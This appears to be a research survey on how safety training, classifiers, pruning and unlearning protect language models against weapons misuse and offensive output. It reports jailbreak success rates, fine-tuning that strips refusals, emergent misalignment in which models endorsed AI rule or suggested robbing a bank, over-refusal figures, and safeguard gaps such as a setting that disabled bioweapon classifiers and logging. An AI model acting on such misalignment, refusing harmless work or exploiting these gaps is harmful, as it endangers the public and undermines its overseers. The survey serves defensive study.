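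Most of these tests covered the same broad range of harms as the training. To test whether training on one kind of harm protects against others, Zou and colleagues split their training data into six categories, trained a separate model on each, and attacked every model on all six. Each model was best protected in the category it was trained on. In Llama, protection in the other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the training data, and training on a broad category, such as harmful and illegal activities, protected the others better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. Mistral's protection varied less across categories.

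Protection carried over between categories, but unevenly. Breadth may matter because a broad category contains examples that resemble many other harms. If so, some of the apparent transfer comes from training on similar examples.

Circuit breakers are now mostly of historical interest. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists them among several defences that later testing found were not robust.

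### From theft to bomb-making

The type of training also affects how far protection spreads. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) split 200 harmful requests evenly between training and testing. They compared ordinary refusal training with unlearning methods, which here make the harmful answers themselves less likely. Their own unlearning method combined the two approaches.

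Hand-written jailbreaks initially succeeded on 67.8% of the held-out requests to Llama. Refusal training lowered this rate only to 54.3%, while the team's unlearning method lowered it to 0.8%. For Mistral, the rate fell from 74.2% to 27.3% with refusal training and to 1.7% with unlearning.

Zhang and colleagues think the difference arises because jailbreaks make requests look very different from one another, while the harmful answers remain similar. They found that a trained Llama had become far less likely to produce specific harmful content it had never seen in training, and less likely to begin an answer to a harmful request with an agreeable phrase such as "Here's a plan". The same phrase could introduce a theft or a bombing, so suppressing it for one would plausibly suppress it for the other.

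Some of this protection was over-refusal. The unlearned Llama refused 29.6% of 250 harmless requests that sound harmful, up from 4.0%. Over-refusal can't explain all of it, though, because circuit breakers trained on the same 100 requests cut the attack success rate to 3.9% while raising over-refusal only to 5.2%.

The researchers made sure that no request appeared in both halves, but they did not hold out whole categories of harm, so a request about one illegal purchase might have helped with a request about another.

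The failures are more informative about offensive output. The attacks that still succeeded often involved requests for open-ended persuasion, such as a post arguing that disabled people are a burden on the economy. Discrimination, hate and harm to children were among the hard cases in a separate set of requests covering 16 types of risk. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the steps for building a bomb are fairly well defined, so training can target them, whereas there are countless ways to write a hateful article. If they are right, protection learned mainly from dangerous instructions will extend to other dangerous instructions more easily than to offensive writing.

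### Removing the weights that produce harm

Orgad and colleagues ran a stricter test across categories, although they deleted weights instead of training the model. They collected harmful answers from a jailbroken copy of each model and gave every weight w a score

I = w × (∂L/∂w)

where L measures how unlikely the model finds the harmful answer, and ∂L/∂w is how fast L changes as the weight changes. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of −0.2 gets a score of −0.1, which means that setting it to zero would raise L by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. The team set the most negative-scoring weights to zero, sparing any that also mattered for ordinary tasks. They removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

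They then chose weights using one category of harm and tested the effect on another, after removing requests that belonged to both. The categories included hate speech, malware, physical harm, adult content and privacy violations. Weights chosen from malware alone substantially reduced the model's ability to produce hate speech and instructions for physical harm, and the effect carried over between almost all pairs of categories. The weights for malware and physical harm overlapped considerably, while those for harmful answers hardly overlapped with those for trivia questions.

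The cross-category result is some of the strongest evidence that offensive output and dangerous instructions have a common root inside a model. The researchers had disabled the models' refusals for this test, so the models could not score well by declining everything. The pruned models often produced incoherent text instead of a usable harmful answer.

The common root may be a product of safety training. Orgad and colleagues could not separate harmful answers from ordinary abilities nearly as well in models without safety training. OLMo's developers released checkpoints from every stage of training, and in these a separation that did not depend on refusal appeared only once training began to reward preferred answers over worse ones. Developers usually train against many harms together, which might lead a model to treat them as one group.

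However, further training on harmful examples largely restored the lost ability. The pruning had disrupted the model's ability to produce harmful answers but left most of the knowledge in place. This seriously limits its use against weapons misuse, where the knowledge is what matters.

A narrower experiment in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) suggests the same. The method uses a deliberately unsafe reference model to identify words or word fragments in a customer's training data that threaten safety. The researchers built that reference model without any privacy examples, then mixed harmful privacy examples into the customer's data. The method still preserved safety much better than ordinary fine-tuning, but the researchers held out only one category of harm.

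### Removing refusals in one area

Training a model to stop refusing requests in one area can also weaken its refusals in others. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral and Qwen models of about 7 billion parameters to stop refusing in one area, then counted refusals in others. They targeted either cybersecurity or a much broader category that they call "safety", drawn from general collections of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused before and after training.

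| Model and targeted area | Cybersecurity | Safety | Toxicity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, cybersecurity | 67 → 6 | 94 → 64 | 100 → 99 | 96.5 → 94.5 |
| Qwen, cybersecurity | 93 → 10 | 98 → 91 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 94.5 |
| Mistral, safety | 67 → 10 | 94 → 37 | 100 → 96.5 | 96.5 → 39.5 |
| Qwen, safety | 93 → 13 | 98 → 18 | 100 → 71 | 100 → 62 |

The cybersecurity rows, which bear closely on the question of shared roots, show very little spread to offensive content. Both models lost most of their cybersecurity refusals but still refused nearly all the toxicity requests. Removing the broad safety refusals weakened refusals in other categories far more, especially cybersecurity and bias. As with circuit breakers, the breadth of the category seems to matter a great deal.

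Qwen's larger drop may come partly from the training method, because the researchers had to retrain all of its weights for the safety version but used a lighter technique for the cybersecurity version. However, they used the lighter technique for both versions of Mistral, and its bias refusals still collapsed only in the safety version.

Mushtaq and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations before training. In an early layer of Mistral, the direction for cybersecurity most resembled the activations for safety requests, while the direction for safety overlapped with every category. The damage after training followed roughly the same pattern. This suggests that developers might be able to predict some side effects before they train, but the evidence is tentative at best because it covers only two starting categories.

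Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), 84 of 138 such runs raised compliance with harmful requests by at least ten percentage points.

### Emergent misalignment

A model that has lost its refusals produces harmful output only when someone asks for it. In emergent misalignment, narrow training makes a model behave badly well outside the subject it was trained on, even when the user's question is innocent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats this as a different failure from weakened refusal, though people often measure the two together.

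Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding answers that contained security flaws and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained only on insecure code can endorse rule by AI, extremist politics and misogyny. Training on a technical harm therefore produced offensive output. This kind of spread from one harm to another barely appeared in the cybersecurity experiment by Mushtaq and colleagues.

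Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with bad advice on eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 requests for each subject and trained separate models on correct and incorrect answers. Only the models trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Versions of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to about the same degree, so the effect can't be just a loss of refusals.

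To explain why training on bad advice affected unrelated behaviour, the OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder to compare activations before and after the training. They singled out one feature that had become more active, which they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. On this account, a model learns what villains are like from its pretraining text, and training on bad advice strengthens that whole persona, including opinions and habits that were not in the advice.

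Later work supports parts of this explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to web documents about villainous characters and domination. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise argues that the fine-tuning draws on something the model already contains.

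If the persona account is right, a model's willingness to write misogynistic text and to give dangerous advice could both come from the character it plays. Answering harmful requests seems to have a separate root. When Orgad and colleagues removed the weights behind harmful answers, the models still became misaligned after training on bad advice. To reduce that effect, they had to find a different set of weights, which was largely shared across bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports advice.

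Adopting a villainous character also doesn't make a model better at biology. The tests measure whether a model shows malicious intent or encourages harm, and a model could do both without giving anyone weapons uplift.

The effect is also less uniform than the early examples suggest. Misalignment varies considerably between test questions, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used the model's activations before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would produce misaligned answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that the phenomenon is more brittle than earlier work implies, because small and seemingly irrelevant properties of the training data changed the results. In the OpenAI experiments, data written by people caused broad misalignment only if the model was already slightly misaligned or had become slightly incoherent.

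Askin and colleagues trained each model on bad answers from one subject (medicine, finance or sport) and one task (giving advice, tutoring, critique or summarising), then tested it on all 12 combinations to see where misalignment spread. It spread easily from one subject to another, but less easily from one task to another. For example, a model trained on bad medical tutoring was more likely to give misaligned answers when tutoring in finance than when giving medical critiques.

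None of the 12 combinations involved hate speech or weapons. Writing an abusive post and explaining a laboratory method differ in task as well as subject, so damage might spread less easily between them than between two kinds of advice.

### Does harm spread more easily than protection?

Experiments on damage and experiments on protection mostly measure different things, so it is hard to tell whether damage spreads more easily than protection. The examples so far could suggest that it does. Training on flawed code led to misogynistic output, while attacks on Llama still succeeded on more than half of held-out harmful requests after it was trained to refuse 100 others.

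Researchers test for emergent misalignment by asking ordinary questions and counting the bad answers, but they usually test protection by trying to make the model misbehave. Suppose one model gives malicious answers to 20% of innocent questions and another resists 80% of attacks (again, invented figures). Most people would call the first broadly misaligned and the second poorly protected, although each misbehaves one time in five. The starting points also differ. Both models that Mushtaq and colleagues used refused every toxicity request at the start, so their scores could only stay the same or fall.

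Good behaviour spreads very easily when researchers test recovery without attackers. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to eliminate the misalignment caused by insecure code. Askin and colleagues found that good answers from most of their 12 combinations brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. In their experiments, recovery depended less on the task than damage did, the opposite of the supposed asymmetry.

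These results may misstate how easy recovery is. *An Emergent Mirage* also found almost immediate recovery at first, but traced much of it to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could move models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. Even genuine recovery returns a model to habits that its developers had already trained heavily, and a few hundred examples would probably not create those habits from nothing.

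Mushtaq and colleagues got a more mixed result when they tried to limit the damage from removing safety refusals by adding examples of refusals from the other areas to the training. Mistral's cybersecurity refusals recovered fully, but its bias refusals ended at 56.5%, up from 39.5% without the added examples and still far below the original 96.5%. However, the same training was still removing refusals in the safety category, so it was teaching the model to refuse in some areas and comply in another.

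Much of the apparent asymmetry therefore looks like an artefact of the tests. The consequences are still asymmetric, because an attacker can choose which category to attack. Protection that spreads to four categories out of five leaves the fifth open, and damage to only one category may affect the one the attacker wanted.

A fair comparison would train two copies of the same model on equal numbers of examples, strengthening defences against hate speech in one copy and weakening them in the other. Researchers would then test both copies on biological weapons requests, with and without attackers, and repeat the experiment by training on biological weapons and testing on hate speech. The pruning experiments by Orgad and colleagues come closest because they cover hate speech and physical harm in the same models. But developers don't protect their models by deleting weights, and physical harm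 is only a rough proxy for biological weapons.

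## Classifiers for offensive content and classifiers for weapons research

Refusal training, circuit breakers and pruning all change the chatbot's weights, so work on one kind of harm can accidentally affect another. Safety classifiers usually run outside the chatbot. A developer can train one on hate speech and another on weapons research, and improving one need not affect the other. Both can still be built with the same method, much of which began in ordinary content moderation.

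### Content moderation in 2022

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a classifier for its early language models. The team first wrote a taxonomy with five main categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and some severe subcategories, such as hateful text that calls for violence. People then labelled example texts according to detailed instructions, and the team trained a model on these labels to score new text in each category.

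Finding enough examples was hard because only 0.04% of the user prompts that the team sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% involved hateful threats. The team therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose which texts people label next. The team picked some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. For rare categories, this found up to 22 times more undesired examples. The team also had GPT-3 write examples of rare material, such as forum posts about self-harm, for people to label.

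An early version of the classifier rated the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. To correct this, the team again used synthetic examples, filling insulting templates with either a demographic group, which made a hateful sentence, or an object such as a black blanket, which made a harmless one. Adding 69,000 of these sentences raised the classifier's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But adding a large amount of unchecked synthetic text made the classifier worse.

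### Constitutional classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, used similar steps against CBRN weapons but had language models do most of the writing and labelling. The work began with a classifier constitution, a set of written rules on allowed and blocked content. In the constitution for chemical weapons, the blocked content includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed content includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. The allowed content matters because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry could easily learn to block all chemistry.

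A model without safety training then writes requests and answers for each category in the constitution. The developers translate and paraphrase these examples, disguise some of them with known jailbreaks, and add harmless text. Finally, they train one classifier to screen the user's request and another to screen the answer. The answer classifier updates its score with every token, so the system can stop an answer before it is finished.

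Developers cover a new danger by writing a new constitution and repeating the process. Sharma and colleagues did this when they moved from CBRN weapons in general to chemical weapons. Developers could use the same process with a constitution about harassment, so the method is as general as refusal training.

The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They had to extract answers to ten CBRN questions, and no report contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

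A later version had a longer list of allowed content and better-chosen thresholds. On chemical weapons, it blocked 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, while the model's refusal training alone blocked 14%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Part of the drop in refusals from 44% came from covering only chemical weapons, but with the full CBRN constitution, the improved method still refused only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

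Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the attacks on the prototype against different combinations of safeguards. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training, 14% with refusal training, 2% with an added request classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. This comparison understates the value of refusal training because the attackers had shaped their questions to get past classifiers, often by making them sound more innocent, and a model has less reason to refuse an innocent-sounding question. Refusal training has also improved since then. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor.

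### A cheap probe before a costlier check

Running a second language model to read every message takes a lot of compute, and a classifier that sees only the answer can miss harm that is obvious when the answer is read with the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) worked on both problems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but used 50% more compute.

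To save money, they put a much cheaper check in front of it. As the chatbot writes, it produces activations anyway, and a linear probe turns these into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If w · x + b is −5, the probability is about 0.7%; if it is 5, the probability is about 99.3%. Much like the refusal direction, w is a direction in the model's activations, but the probe reads the activations without changing the model.

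Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

In the finished system, the probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% to a separate classifier. The system then combines their raw scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. A flag from the probe leads only to a second check, so the developers can tolerate many false alarms at this stage. The probe and the classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than either does alone.

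| System | Cost of running it (original system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The last system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, but testers found too few serious weaknesses in either system to show which is more robust. They found one in the last system, in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, and two in the exchange classifier, in 226,000 attempts. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the last system.

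All of this training and testing concerned CBRN weapons. A developer could presumably train a probe for hate speech in the same way, but these results don't show whether one probe could detect both. It would be useful to test whether a probe trained only on weapons requests also detects hate speech. If it did, that would be evidence that the model uses some of the same internal mechanisms for both.

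According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a different first stage, a fast classifier that checks whether the conversation is about biology. Filtering by topic is a reasonable way to find conversations that deserve a closer look, but it would work badly for hate speech. The nearest equivalent would be to flag every mention of race or religion, which is close to the mistake that Markov and colleagues had to correct and would mostly affect the people the classifier is meant to protect.

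### Where to set the threshold

A classifier produces a score, and the developer has to decide how high the score must be before the system blocks a request. Suppose the classifier gives a request a probability p of being harmful. Let c be the cost of a false alarm, which means blocking a harmless request, and let L be the cost of a miss, which means answering a harmful one. The expected costs are then

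cost of blocking = (1 − p) × c

cost of answering = p × L

Blocking is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × c. Rearranging this gives the threshold

p* = c / (c + L)

and the system should block anything with a probability above p*. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 9, the threshold is 1/10, so the system should block requests that are more than 10% likely to be harmful. If a miss costs 9,999, the threshold is 1/10,000, or 0.01%. The first pair of costs might suit a crude joke and the second a request about a dangerous virus, although the numbers are only illustrations.

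Under this formula, a developer might reasonably block a question that is almost certainly harmless. Ziegler and colleagues' filter for fictional injuries had a threshold of about 0.002. If its scores were true probabilities, this would mean treating a miss as about 500 times worse than a false alarm.

But nobody knows L for a biological weapon. A single missed request rarely accounts for the full harm of an attack, because an attacker needs help with many steps and then has to do the laboratory work. Sharma and colleagues modelled this roughly, using their most successful attacker, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. In a simplified version of their model, an attacker who needs ten detailed answers and has a 60% chance of getting each one has a 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of getting them all. Real attackers can try again, and the steps are neither independent nor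 equally hard, so the true figure could be much higher. Still, a classifier that misses some requests may prevent most of these attacks, while it offers less protection against someone who wants a racist tirade and needs to succeed only once.

The harm from a false alarm, c, also varies. Blocking a question about a virus may barely affect a curious student but delay a vaccine researcher for days. If c rises from 1 to 100 while L stays at 9,999, the threshold rises from 0.01% to about 1%.

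### Rare harms and false alarms

How often a classifier's flags are right depends on how common harmful requests are. If h is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the share of harmful requests that the classifier detects, and f is the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake, then

share of flags that are right = (d × h) / (d × h + f × (1 − h))

A classifier might detect 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless ones. If 1 in 100 of a million requests were harmful, it would flag 9,900 of the 10,000 harmful requests and 990 harmless ones, so about 91% of its flags would be right. If only 1 in 100,000 were harmful, it would flag practically all ten harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its flags would be right.

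The same classifier therefore looks excellent in one setting and terrible in the other. Better engineering helps only a little. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, about the rate at which Cunningham and colleagues' system refused ordinary traffic, only about 2% of flags would be correct in the rarer case.

Whether the system should block a flagged request with a 1% chance of being harmful depends on how much harm a wrong answer or a wrong refusal would do. The system should answer if the request is for the crude joke, because 1% is well below the 10% threshold. It should block a request about the dangerous virus, where 1% is 100 times the 0.01% threshold, even though 99 of every 100 people it blocks have done nothing wrong.

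Some kinds of offensive content are also rare. At the rates that Markov and colleagues found in 2022, the same hypothetical classifier would be right in about 28% of its flags for self-harm and 14% of its flags for hateful threats. Rarity also made it harder for them to check the quality of their human labels. When almost every text is harmless, a labeller who marks everything as harmless looks almost perfectly accurate, so they checked samples that people had labelled as undesired or that the model rated as likely to be. The two uses differ more in how much harm a miss can cause.

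### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that both have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had separate classifiers for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry. When one of these classifiers flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. According to the system card, a safety document published with the models (Anthropic, 2026), flagged requests from developers who connected to Fable 5 directly were blocked by default, with a stated reason, but developers could turn on fallback to the older model.

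Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. Partners that defend important software received it without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version with the cybersecurity safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones. Because the classifiers are separate systems, the company can remove one defence for one group of users without weakening any other. Developers can't easily do this with refusal training, because all the defences share the same weights.

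Anthropic had used classifiers to block a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. It decided this might no longer be enough, partly because the new model could do useful scientific work and partly because the company was worried about well-resourced attackers. In one test, the model predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapies use such viruses to deliver treatments, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. The system card concludes that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of biological weapon, but says this judgement is much less clear than it was for earlier models.

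In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company released Fable 5 when it did because it had become more confident in the safeguards. Those safeguards also restricted legitimate users. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would send some scientific questions to an older model.

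Fallback makes a strict threshold easier to justify, because a user who gets a slightly worse answer loses less than one who gets no answer. If this reduces the harm of a false alarm from 1 to 0.2, and the harm of a miss stays at 9,999, the best threshold falls from 0.01% to about 0.002%.

However, the formula so far assumes that stepping in prevents all the harm. If harm of cost k remains after the system has stepped in, the threshold becomes

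p* = c / (c + L − k)

If the older model is much worse at designing viruses, k is small compared with L, so the threshold hardly changes. For offensive output, the older model may be nearly as harmful as the new one, since writing a slur takes very little skill. If c = 1, L = 9 and k = 8, the threshold rises from 10% to 50%, and if k equals L there is no reason to fall back. The older model might still refuse, but the protection would then come from its refusal training. Fallback is therefore suited to harms that depend on what a model can do.

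### Narrowing the blocks

The August update that cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85% used the same process as the original constitutional classifiers. Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, generated new training data from it, and retrained the classifier. As a result, Fable 5 can help people interpret laboratory results and understand symptoms.

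The classifier still has what Anthropic calls a safety margin, a band of requests that it blocks even though they are very likely harmless. A low p* produces such a band. The company can narrow it without taking more risk if the classifier gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose an older version gave a question about a blood test a 0.05% probability of being harmful, and a newer one gives it 0.001%. With the same threshold of 0.01%, the older version blocks the question and the newer one lets it through.

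Changing the rules can also reduce false alarms. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version in September, says that users of its coding tool would see about 60% fewer interventions from the cybersecurity safeguards. This was partly because Anthropic now allowed the model to look for flaws in software, though not to write programs that exploit them, so the 60% doesn't measure how much better the classifier had become at spotting attackers. Requests about life sciences research and development still went to the Opus models.

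### A gap in the biology safeguards

*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people with access to these platforms generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even an attacker with only basic technical training.

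The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could have noticed a suspicious exchange at the time. Anthropic later had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent during those eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing.

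Those 62 transcripts give a rough idea of how rare suspicious biology requests can be, although a transcript can contain several exchanges and the contractors were not typical users. The case also shows a weakness of keeping safeguards separate from the model. Unlike refusal training, separate safeguards can be removed by a setting. This lets Anthropic lift its biology safeguards for a vetted scientist, but it also allowed one setting to lift them for 50,000 contractors.

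Mistakes of this kind can happen with a classifier for any harm. Sharma and colleagues found a smaller one during their tests, a fault that let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. At first it looked as though somebody had found a universal jailbreak.

### Why one conversation may not be enough

Markov and colleagues treat "I will kill you" as violent but accept that it may be unobjectionable in fiction, and a classifier can often detect from the surrounding text that a passage is fiction. When a vaccine maker and an attacker ask the same question about growing a virus, the text may contain no comparable clue to distinguish them, so even a better classifier may not help.

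One response is to give partial help, as safe-completion training does. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tests a separate controller for biology assistants that scores each exchange from 0 to 1. It allows the answer if the score is below 0.24, adds a warning from 0.24, removes some of the content from 0.45, and refuses from 0.70. Part of the score comes from counting phrases that ask for things like exact quantities or step-by-step instructions. Graded responses make false alarms less harmful, but the score still depends on how people word their questions and doesn't measure why they are asking.

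Information from other conversations can help more. Suppose 1 in 100,000 people who ask about biology is an attacker, and attackers are five times as likely as everyone else to ask a particular question. Anyone who asks it has about a 0.005% chance of being an attacker, below the 0.01% threshold. If the same person asks four such questions on different days, and the questions are independent clues, the odds rise from the original 1 in 100,000 by a factor of 5⁴, or 625, to about 0.6%, far above the threshold. A classifier that looked at each conversation separately would have let all four through. Real questions are not independent, since one project naturally leads to several of them, so the true increase would be smaller.

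Anthropic and OpenAI both now collect this kind of evidence. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep all traffic from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI's monitoring of high-risk users now uses more context to catch misuse of Astra in cyberattacks, and Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts considered risky.

This means storing private conversations, which many businesses don't want. To address this, Anthropic has a system that runs automated monitoring on data kept in the customer's own cloud storage. By default, the customer does any human review.

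A user's identity can also justify answering a request that would otherwise be blocked, which is why some systems offer vetted access. Suppose a request about virus design has a 1% chance of coming from an attacker, so the classifier should block it. If the user has passed a check that nearly all genuine researchers pass but only 1 attacker in 1,000 does, the chance falls to about 0.001%, and the system can safely answer. Anthropic now has separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's latest model without the full safeguards is still available only to vetted organisations.

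The benefit depends heavily on the quality of the check, and a scientific career is weak evidence of good intentions. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including in biology. According to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026), the five biology cases involved scientists whose research could have supported the development of biological weapons. A check based only on training in biology might well have passed them all.

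Governments have also become involved in deciding who gets access. Three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend both models. The company later restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations with the government's approval, and is developing its life sciences programme in partnership with it.

### How developers moderate offensive content now

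The categories of offensive content have changed little since 2022. *ProGuard* (2025), a moderation system for text and images, still has separate categories for sexual content, hate, self-harm, sexual content involving minors and threatening hate speech, with definitions close to those Markov and colleagues used.

None of the new classifiers that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 covers these subjects. They cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on building rival AI models. In tests before the launch, the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. According to the system card, Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on its website, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. It also planned to improve the training of later models.

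Blocking is often the wrong response to someone in distress. The threshold formula treats a correct block as a success, but a person who writes about suicide and gets no useful reply may be worse off. In the formula, k is large, so a classifier has less to gain from blocking and the quality of the model's own answer matters more. A classifier can still help if its flag leads to a better answer or a helpline number. A request for help with a nerve agent involves no comparable person to look after, and a refusal is most of what is needed.

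The two areas also differ in who can adjust the rules. Markov and colleagues wanted their classifier to give OpenAI's customers finer control over content, for example in educational products. A fiction-writing service can accept violent scenes that a homework app for children should block, and each can apply one rule to all its users. For weapons research, an app's purpose is a much weaker guide to the risk, so Anthropic keeps its own limits in place and relaxes them for organisations it has vetted.

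Harassment is probably the offensive content that most resembles weapons research in this respect. Someone who wants to torment a former partner could ask for many fairly mild messages on different days. A classifier that scored each message separately might flag none of them, while one that scored the whole series together would be much more likely to detect the campaign.

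## Unlearning and data filtering for dangerous knowledge and for offensive speech

Anyone who downloads a model can run it without a safety classifier. Developers can also try to make the model itself less capable of harm, by filtering harmful material out of the training data or by making a trained model unlearn it. Both techniques have worked better against dangerous knowledge than against offensive speech.

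### Knowledge and tendency

A model can give someone a working laboratory protocol only if it knows the protocol or can work it out. Writing abuse requires much less knowledge. A model that has never seen a slur can still call a group of people vermin, a word it could have learned from ordinary text about pest control.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes knowledge from propensities. Scientific knowledge is precise, and a model gets it from a small share of its training documents. Toxicity and willingness to comply with harmful requests are propensities, meaning tendencies that a model can show without any specific knowledge.

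"Removal" has a fairly clear meaning for knowledge. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes the gold standard as a model indistinguishable from one trained without the material. This standard is harder to define for abuse, because a model trained without any hateful text would still have the vocabulary and grammar to write some. Developers could settle for a model that rarely writes abuse, but refusal training already aims for that. A model that couldn't write abuse at all would probably also have lost a good deal of ordinary language and the ability to recognise or discuss abuse.

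The distinction is imperfect. Some hateful phrases are coded, so a model can use them only if it has seen them. Describing a method of suicide also takes knowledge, much of which is ordinary medicine. And a model that knows how to make a weapon may still refuse to help, which is why refusal training is useful against weapons misuse.

### Unlearning with RMU

The best-known test of unlearning for weapons knowledge is *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The published version of this Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. Publishing truly dangerous questions would help attackers, so experts wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with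 a weapon, but a model with a high score may still be unable to help because it can't put the facts together.

As a check, the team tested models on 122 biology questions it considered too sensitive to publish. The models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

The same team developed an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. Like circuit breakers, it uses a frozen copy of the model and a trainable one. It also needs two collections of text: a forget set of biology papers and hacking material, and a retain set of harmless text, in this case from Wikipedia. Training adjusts the trainable copy to reduce

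L = |a − c × u|² + α × |b − b′|²

averaged over the text. In the first term, a is the trainable copy's activation on dangerous text, u is a random direction of length 1 that the developers pick once and keep, and c is a number that says how far along that direction the activation should go. In the second term, b and b′ are the activations of the trainable and frozen copies on harmless text, and α sets how much weight the harmless text gets.

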